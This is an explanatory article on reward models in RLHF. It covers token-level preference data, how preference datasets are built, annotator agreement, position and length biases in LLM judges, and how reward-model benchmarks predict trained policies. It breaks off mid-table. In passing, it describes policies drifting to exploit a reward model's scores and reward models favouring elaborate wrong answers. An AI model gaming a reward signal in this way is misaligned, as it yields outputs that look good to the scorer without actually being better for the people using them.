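# Token-level preference data and the evaluation of reward models in RLHF

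## What is a reward model, and what would a preference about a single token be?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to be higher for better responses. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which one a person, or often another language model, preferred. They then use its scores to train a language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of the longer series of training stages that language models now go through.

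Token-level preference data records preferences about individual tokens, the small units of text that language models process, rather than about whole responses. Researchers use the phrase for several very different kinds of data.

### Tokens, prompts and policies

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a fragment of computer code or an emoji. Each language model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) worked with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens (Meta's Llama 3) and about 256,000 (Google's Gemma). One English word can take up several entries, since "love", "Love" and "LOVE" are different tokens, as are "love" with and without a leading space.

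A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until it picks a special end-of-sequence token. The text at the start is the prompt, and the tokens that follow are the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

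In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, and a complete response usually counts as one action and receives one reward.

### The steps of RLHF

A model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text mostly continues the text it is given. If the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", it may produce "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of an answer. RLHF starts from such a model and usually has three steps.

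1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of prompts with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of extending them. This is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning.
2. They collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into one number.
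3. The policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

Lambert reports that training InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, took about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

An earlier OpenAI project applied the procedure to summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to choose the better of two summaries of a post, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. They trained a reward model on the choices, then used it to train a policy. Human judges chose the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries over Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had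 only supervised training. The labels were noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

### From preferences to a score

Because people disagree, a reward model has to predict how likely a preference is, and most reward models do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and assumes that a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so researchers write the strength as exp(r), where r is the network's score. The probability then depends only on the difference between two scores:

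P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the reward model gives the label a probability of σ(1.5), about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeler had picked the other response, the same scores would have given the label a probability of 0.18 and a loss of about 1.70. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69 whichever response the labeler picks. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is proportional to the probability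 that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.18 for the original label and 0.82 for the reversed one, so pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently change the model little.

The formula is an assumption about how judgments work. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls it a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and has remained in use.

Since only the gap counts, scores have no absolute zero. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102.0 and 100.5, which leaves the gap, the probability and the loss unchanged. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first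 response is better, because the training pairs never compare responses to different prompts. Developers can set a zero by convention, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. A single score is also not the probability that a response is correct. A system that needs that probability, for instance to decide when to withhold an answer, has to add a separate calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

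A language model computes an internal state at every token, and the extra layer could turn each of these states into a number. A standard reward model uses only the number at the last token, normally the end-of-sequence token, as the score. It does so because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole response. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, notes that standard training discards the outputs at all earlier positions, which leaves them close to noise.

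### Using the score

A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it saw in training, and a policy that chases high scores can drift away from such text. Developers limit the drift with a KL penalty. Writing π for the policy's probability of a response and π₀ for the starting model's, they replace the plain score with

r(response) − β log [π(response) / π₀(response)]

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps outputs near those that the reward model has seen and discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. The best possible policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales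 the results so that they sum to 1. A lead of 1.5 points in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response against the lower-scoring one by about 4.5 when β = 1 and about 20 when β = 0.5.

Best-of-N sampling uses the score without any further training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the ranking affects the choice, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

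Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty and solved it for the reward. The result is β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on preference pairs:

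DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to about 0.63. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward in DPO is too. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) criticises this sum for treating every token as equally important to the quality of the response.

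### Many differences, one bit

Lambert illustrates a preference pair with a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The chosen response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected response mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff" and concludes that it is basically just physics.

The chosen response is more informative. It is also more formal and longer (23 words against 19), contains a technical term and a proper name, and opens with "The sky is" where the other has "The sky appears". The label is a single bit that records none of these differences, so a reward model could fit it by rewarding correct explanations, formal language, length, capital letters in mid-sentence or any mixture of these. More pairs help only if they include some in which these features don't occur together, such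 as pairs where the longer answer is worse. If two features nearly always occur together in the chosen responses, the labels cannot determine which one the model should reward. Length is the best-known feature of this kind.

Labelers may record how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary choice before training, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*. The label is also relative, so both responses in a pair can be wrong, with the chosen one only less bad than the other.

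To learn what affects a reward model's score, an experimenter would ideally compare responses that differ in only one respect. In the extreme case, the responses differ by a single token.

### Three kinds of token-level preference data

A preference about a single token can be a comparison between two responses that are each one token long. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models each score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A small reward model built on Gemma 2 gave one form of "love" 4.34 and "miracle" 3.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies that a judge would choose "love" about 62% of the time. This preference comes from the reward model rather than a human label, but a dataset of human choices between such answers would have the same form. The two answers are the same length in tokens and have no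 internal word order, though they can still differ in meaning, capitalisation and how common they are.

A single-token pair compares two possible next tokens after the same prompt and the same preceding text. For the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" and the beginning "7 × 8 =", the chosen token might be "56" and the rejected one "54". Unlike a one-token response, the token need not be a complete answer, and its value may lie in what tends to follow it. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search for "pivotal" tokens, which sharply change the chance that the finished answer will be correct. The developers built DPO pairs around these tokens. In the report's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o starts a mathematics problem with a 31% chance of solving it. The developers re-estimated this chance after each token of a response by having GPT-4o complete the answer 529 times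 from that point.

Labels can also apply to tokens or spans within a single response, with no second response to compare. Nikulkov gives the example of a model that is asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and writes 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. The seventh number should be 8. A label on the whole response could mark it only as bad or as worse than an alternative, while token labels can mark only the "10" as wrong. Process reward models, which score mathematical reasoning, use coarser labels, one per step, usually correct, neutral or incorrect.

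Methods with "token-level" in their name often use none of these data. *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on reducing sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in dialogue for clinical autism intervention, surveys methods that refine DPO by weighting some tokens more heavily or training on only a selected few. Many of them start from ordinary pairs of full responses and infer which tokens matter. The token weights are therefore estimates, and the human judgment still covers the whole response. Outcome reward models, which predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, can also appear to be trained on token-level judgments. Lambert explains that they make a prediction at every token, but that their training copies the label for the final answer onto each one. In a wrong solution, the tokens of the correct steps therefore carry the same label as the token where the mistake occurred.

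## How are pairwise preference datasets collected?

A preference pair needs a prompt, two responses and a label, and developers have to decide where each of these comes from. The chip company Nvidia has published unusually detailed accounts of its choices. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each of which went through these steps:

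1. The team took a prompt from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. General and scientific prompts came from WildChat, and prompts about code or in languages other than English came from ShareGPT.
2. Two different language models, out of a pool of 17, each wrote a response. Automated and manual checks removed unsafe material.
3. Three to five people compared the responses independently. They chose a score from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero, or marked both responses as invalid. They also wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice.
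4. The team dropped the comparison if anyone had marked both responses as invalid. Otherwise they kept the three scores that lay closest together, dropped the comparison if these spanned more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number.
5. A negative average made Response 1 the chosen response and a positive one made it Response 2. The team left averages of zero out of reward model training.

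For example, scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the comparison is dropped. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 pass that check, but their average rounds to zero, so they produce no training pair.

### Choices that differ between datasets

Many developers prefer "on-policy" responses, which come from the model they are training (the policy) or a closely related one. Lambert explains that each model has its own writing patterns, and that preference data is more useful when it covers the patterns the policy will produce. For OpenAI's summarization dataset, Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from the current policy, earlier models, best-of-N sampling and Reddit users. They retrained the reward model as new labels came in and sampled from the new policies, without a systematic plan for which models to compare.

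Some datasets have more than two responses per prompt. A full ranking of four responses contains six pairs, but developers don't always use them all. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. A widely used conversion to pairs averages each response's four ratings, takes the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picks the rejected one at random from the other three.

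Ratings miss some preferences that direct comparisons record. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025), annotators rated each of two responses and then compared them. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases.

Training can also use the strength of a preference. HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss of each pair by 1, 2 or 3, according to how much better the chosen response was. This raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a test built from preference pairs, from 91.5 to 92.7.

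### The main public datasets

| Dataset | Size | Source of responses | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020) | 64,832 pairs | OpenAI models at several stages of training, and Reddit users | Hired labelers, usually one per pair |
| Anthropic HH (2022) | Over 160,000 pairs | Mainly one 52-billion-parameter model | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 64,000 prompts with four responses each | Four models per prompt, from a pool of 17 | GPT-4 |
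| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 7,118 pairs | Language models | Three to five people for most pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons, including ties | Two models per prompt, from a pool of 17 | Three to five people per pair |
| TOUMAII (2026) | 4,515,503 pairs | Existing transcripts (chosen) and six small models (rejected) | A program |

HH ("Helpful and Harmless") was the first open dataset of human preferences that covered general conversation. Its responses came from models that are weak by later standards, and its crowdworker labels are noisy. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers, which made labels cheap but made their quality depend on GPT-4's judgment, including its tendency to favour its own writing.

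According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Preference (2024) combines data from several sources, including HelpSteer2, Magpie, OffsetBias and WildGuard, with some labels from people and others from language models. A reward model trained on it therefore learns from preferences collected in several ways.

*TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) covers tool calls, the structured requests that a language model sends to other software, such as a weather service. Its pairs come from transcripts of successful tool use. The call in the transcript became the chosen response. Small models then attempted the same step, and an attempt that differed from the transcript became the rejected response. Only 46.8% of the 9.65 million candidate pairs survived filtering, mostly because many attempts matched the transcript.

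In one pair, a user asks for the price of Bitcoin, and the two calls differ only in whether the currency code is "usd" or "USD". A case-sensitive service would reject the second. This is close to a single-token pair, and nobody had to judge it. But a call can differ from the transcript and still work, in which case the pair teaches a false distinction.

TOUMAII also has no examples in which the right action is to make no call. After DPO on four separate samples of the data, a 3-billion-parameter model recognised such cases about 68% of the time on average, down from 76% before training.

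### How often annotators agree

People who compare the same two responses often disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports 63% agreement on HH's helpfulness data, compared with the 50% expected from random labels. OpenAI trained its labelers closely, gave them feedback and dismissed the weakest, and they agreed with one another 72% of the time. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

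Collecting more labels per pair averages out some of the noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for one labeler. A simple model in which everyone, including the researchers, independently picks the better summary with probability p predicts a similar gain. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.72 when p is about 0.83. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The model assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was ordinary error. The OpenAI team still collected only one label for most pairs so that it could cover more of them.

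People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers that did or did not use personal information about them. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. With 75 repeats, the overall figure is uncertain by at least ten points either way.

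Nvidia's agreement figures look much better, largely because of filtering. The company uses a weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For HelpSteer2-Preference, κ was 0.489 on the raw scores. Keeping only the three closest scores for each comparison and dropping comparisons with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing comparisons with an average score of zero raised it to 0.878. These steps select for agreement, so κ was bound to rise. The final figure measures agreement among the remaining labels and is a poor guide to how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

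It is unclear how much filtering helps the reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed the 22% of samples whose average preference was zero because they expected them to add noise. When Stiennon and colleagues removed low-confidence labels or labels from less reliable workers, the reward model generally became less accurate. Their low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still helped.

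### Instructions, ties and interfaces

Annotators follow written guidelines, which partly determine what the reward model learns. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rank four criteria: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. They tell annotators to penalise unnecessary length and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses. Yet in their example of a slight preference, the longer of two correct answers about photosynthesis wins for its style, formatting and additional facts. OpenAI's instructions for summaries put conciseness fifth of six criteria. The same pair could therefore get opposite labels under different guidelines.

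Labels can also differ between the companies that supply annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, with scores peaking near −2 and +2, while scores from Translated's annotators, who handled the multilingual prompts, clustered around zero. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less in quality. Either way, comparisons that average to zero are left out of training, so the multilingual part probably loses more of its data.

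Nvidia offers no tie option because it wants annotators to look closely at small differences. People often declare a tie when they can. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let participants answer "about the same", and 148 of its 821 usable judgments were ties. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), which collected 20,000 preferences between spoken responses, offered "negligibly better" as a substitute for a tie. A forced choice gives the developer more labels, but an annotator who sees no difference in quality has to decide on some other basis, such as length, style or position on the screen.

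The interface can also change what annotators notice. OpenAI had its labelers write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. Lambert notes that there has been little study of how small interface changes affect preferences.

### The effect of showing one response first

In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. They may favour what they read last, but stronger models may also have supplied more of the second responses. Showing the same pairs in both orders would distinguish between these explanations. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average score was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so neither position had a noticeable overall advantage.

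The effect is often much larger in LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare responses. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee et al., 2023) measured it by showing each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counting how often the judge picked the same position both times. A judge that guessed at random would pick the first position both times in 25% of pairs and the second both times in another 25%.

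Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, using summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of pairs in which they picked the same position twice ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). DeepSeek-V3.1's choices were not random, although random guessing would give a similar rate. With the article placed before the summaries, it picked the first position twice about 52 times as often as it picked the second position twice.

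The favoured position also depended on the layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues had already made the summaries similar in length, and they suggest that judges fall back on position when they find little difference in quality. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when the judges were allowed to answer "equal" and were made to reflect on each criterion before deciding.

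Results vary widely with the judge and the task:

- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that position decided between 8% and 84% of a judge's choices, with a median of 40%.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, found a preference for the first response on every criterion. Verdicts were consistent across the two orders in 60% of English comparisons and 73% of Urdu ones.
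- In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), LLM judges ranked five responses at a time. Each position won between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without any order effect.

Developers can randomise the order of the two responses so that position doesn't systematically favour either one, but this leaves noise in the labels. Suppose position decides 40% of a judge's choices and the judge prefers response A in 80% of the rest. With a random order, A wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time. Developers can also show every pair in both orders and keep only the consistent verdicts. This removes most of the labels that position decided, but it doubles the number of judgments and discards many close pairs.

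A standard reward model reads one response at a time, so the order of the responses in a pair can affect it only through the labels. If the order is random, the effect is mostly noise. But if one language model's responses usually appear in the position annotators favour, the reward model can learn to reward that model's style.

An evaluator that reads both responses together can learn the order itself. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same work, which had reported about 95% accuracy on HH pairs shown in a fixed order. When the order was swapped, the evaluator still preferred whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. Writing s(c, r) for its score when the chosen reply comes first and s(r, c) for its score when the rejected reply does, with positive scores favouring the first reply, the correction separates two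 parts:

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

If the two scores are 2.0 and 0.6, the content part is 0.7 and the order part is 1.3. The evaluator picks whichever reply is shown first both times, even though the content part correctly favours the chosen reply. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part.

### Human and synthetic data on the same budget

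LLM judges are popular despite these problems because they are cheap. Banerjee and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or synthetic preference data. Based on an earlier crowdwork project, they estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30. Their synthetic pairs cost about $0.01 each for helpfulness and $0.02 for summarization, so $100 bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

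An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the synthetic prompts and both responses, using a randomly chosen persona each time for variety. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then judged each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. The human data came from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, HH and OpenAI's summarization comparisons.

The team trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first on the chosen responses alone and then with DPO. They tested budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also $13,000 for human data. Another LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' responses with the chosen responses in held-out human data.

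Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the team tested both. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and results then levelled off or fell. Training on the human-annotated HelpSteer3 dataset barely improved the models at budgets of up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

In summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. The Llama model's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Small amounts of human data made the Qwen model worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, and reached 53% only after 12,000. Spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data generally did worse than using the better source alone.

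Price does not explain the whole gap. A few hundred dollars buys between 10,000 and 20,000 synthetic summary pairs, and the Qwen model did better with those than with 12,000 human pairs. But the study can't show that LLM labels are better than human ones, because the prompts and responses also differed. The synthetic helpfulness data imitated the format and length of HH, which also supplied the test prompts. That resemblance can't fully explain the gap either, since models trained on HH itself did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3.

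The choice of judge also matters. The judge was a language model from a different company than the model that labelled the synthetic data, but the two may still share preferences that people don't. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task and agreed with it 66% to 78% of the time. They agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

The judge was also instructed to penalise excessive length heavily in summaries. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, while models trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92, so length may explain some of the gap in summarization.

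The human price of $1.30 per comparison is also uncertain, and is probably too low for data like HelpSteer3, which needed several annotators per pair. The study trained policies directly with DPO, so it did not measure whether the two kinds of data produce different reward models.

Human preference data varies widely in quality. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and models trained on it ended up worse than before training. Reddit scores also reflect humour and visibility, and forum comments differ in style from a chatbot's answers.

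### How length and style get into the pairs

A response's length can affect whether the judge prefers it. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, and winners were 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. After the models rewrote their summaries until each was about 10% as long as its article, the longer summary won only 57% of the time. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can contain more of the article.

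People often favour longer responses too. *PRIMEAPE* reports that people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer response 11.3 percentage points more often than human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B chose it slightly less often than they did.

Length and style can also become correlated with the preference label through the choice of models, before anyone compares the responses. Some developers assume that a stronger model's answer is better and use it as the chosen response. A dataset published by Intel, for example, takes its chosen responses from GPT-4 and its rejected ones from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Any consistent difference between the two models' answers, such as longer answers, more lists or a particular way of opening, then correlates with the label across the dataset.

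*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of building preference pairs for safety training, using 10,000 prompts and six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. In another, the model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.

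With GPT-4o's responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could easily separate chosen from rejected responses. The loss fell slowly with the model's own responses. Models trained on their own responses were also the hardest to trick into giving harmful answers, while using a stronger model's responses directly gave some of the worst results. The two methods performed about equally on general benchmarks.

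The team concludes that the models learned superficial differences in style. The classifier easily told the two sets of responses apart, but its success does not identify which features differed, so length may have mattered a lot or not at all. Taking both responses from one model removes the differences between models, though the reward model that picks the preferred response can still favour length or style.

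## How are reward models tested, and does a high test score predict a better trained model?

Reward models are usually tested by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. A more direct test is to train a policy against each candidate reward model and have people judge the policies. That is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on accuracy and hope it predicts how well people would rate the trained policy.

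### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that each label names the better response with probability p, and that the errors are random. A reward model that always picks the better response then matches the labels only p of the time. One that picks it with probability q also matches some wrong labels by making the same mistake, so

measured accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

We can estimate p from a, the rate at which two annotators agree, by inverting the earlier formula for agreement to get p = ½[1 + √(2a − 1)]. Agreement on Anthropic's HH data is 63%, so p is about 0.75, and no reward model should score much above 75% on those labels. For OpenAI's labelers, the limit is the 83% estimated earlier.

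Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between reward models. If each label is correct with probability p = 0.75, a reward model that picks the better response 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that picks it 80% of the time scores 65%.

The true limit is lower if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of people prefer the same response in half of the pairs, and 60% do in the other half. Two annotators then agree 67% of the time, so the formula gives a limit of 79%. But a reward model that always picks the majority's choice matches only 75% of individual labels.

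But a reward model gains accuracy by copying errors that annotators share. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. On the harder prompts, a baseline that prefers longer answers (NaiveVerbosityModel) matched 59.8% of the votes, according to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, matched 59.3%, and the best scorer, a panel of LLM judges, matched 68.6%. Each comparison has only one vote, so we can't tell from these data how much of the remaining 31% is noise.

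### How the main benchmarks build their items

Benchmark developers can avoid some of this noise by using pairs where one response is demonstrably worse. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. According to Frick and colleagues, many of its pairs came from existing chatbot tests, with labels checked by hand. Others contrasted correct code with buggy code, or a refusal with an answer. Reward models soon scored above 90%.

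Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder by pairing each correct response with three incorrect ones, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. This keeps the benchmark separate from the public tests that developers later use on the trained policy. Each of its six parts has its own way of deciding which responses are correct:

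- **Factuality:** two language models must independently agree that a response is accurate or inaccurate.
- **Precise instruction following:** a program checks a constraint, such as answering without the letter "u".
- **Math:** the developers took the majority answer from several attempts and then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o judged responses against rubrics for when a model should comply, and people verified the results.
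- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, so they miss the point of the original.
- **Ties:** the questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

The ties are unusual because they test the size of score gaps. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" when both are right does badly, even if it scores every wrong answer lower. Some of the answers in the ties are only about one token long.

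RewardBench 2 does not systematically vary style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that the better response in many earlier test pairs came from a stronger language model, so a reward model could pass by recognising that model's style. In most of their own pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains an error, sometimes just one wrong word. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. A reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong response raised its score to 4.66.

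To separate style from content, the team wrote each correct and each incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). Every correct version meets every incorrect version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

- In three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style.
- In three "easy" ones, the correct response is the more elaborate.
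- In three "hard" ones, the incorrect response is the more elaborate.

The top reward model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Since the content is meant to be the same in all three, the drop measures the effect of style. On hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%, so it usually rated the more elaborate wrong answer higher. A few models do better on hard comparisons than on easy ones. For example, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model trained with DPO, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones.

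*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results for general-purpose language models acting as judges. The table gives the best score on each test.

| Test | Random guessing | Leading score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, one correct response in four | 25% | 84.1% | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Malik and colleagues, June 2025 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 50% | 93.4% | GPT-5-chat | Lai and colleagues, February 2026 |
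| HelpSteer3, human labels | 50% | 79.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Lai and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 50% | 69.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lai and colleagues, February 2026 |
| RM-Bench, all comparisons | 50% | 70.1% | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues, October 2024 |

The two RewardBench 2 figures are not comparable, because a judge that gets 93.4% of pairs right would beat all three wrong responses only about 81% of the time if its errors were independent. Among the 2026 results, accuracy is highest where the labels can be checked and lowest where each label is a single vote from a member of the public. Label noise would produce this pattern, but the items also differ in difficulty.

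### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues also checked whether such scores predict the quality of a trained policy. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines the Chatbot Arena votes with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Four language models supplied 32 responses to each of these prompts. The team then ran this experiment with nine well-known reward models:

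1. They collected 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena and 1,000 from two academic benchmarks.
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each prompt, for a total of 128,000.
3. Each reward model scored all the responses. Its highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The draw was the same for all nine reward models.
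4. The team trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each of the nine resulting datasets.
5. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models with one another and with three untrained ones, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

The votes give each policy an Arena score, in which a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of comparisons.

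| Reward model | Accuracy on votes, harder prompts | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
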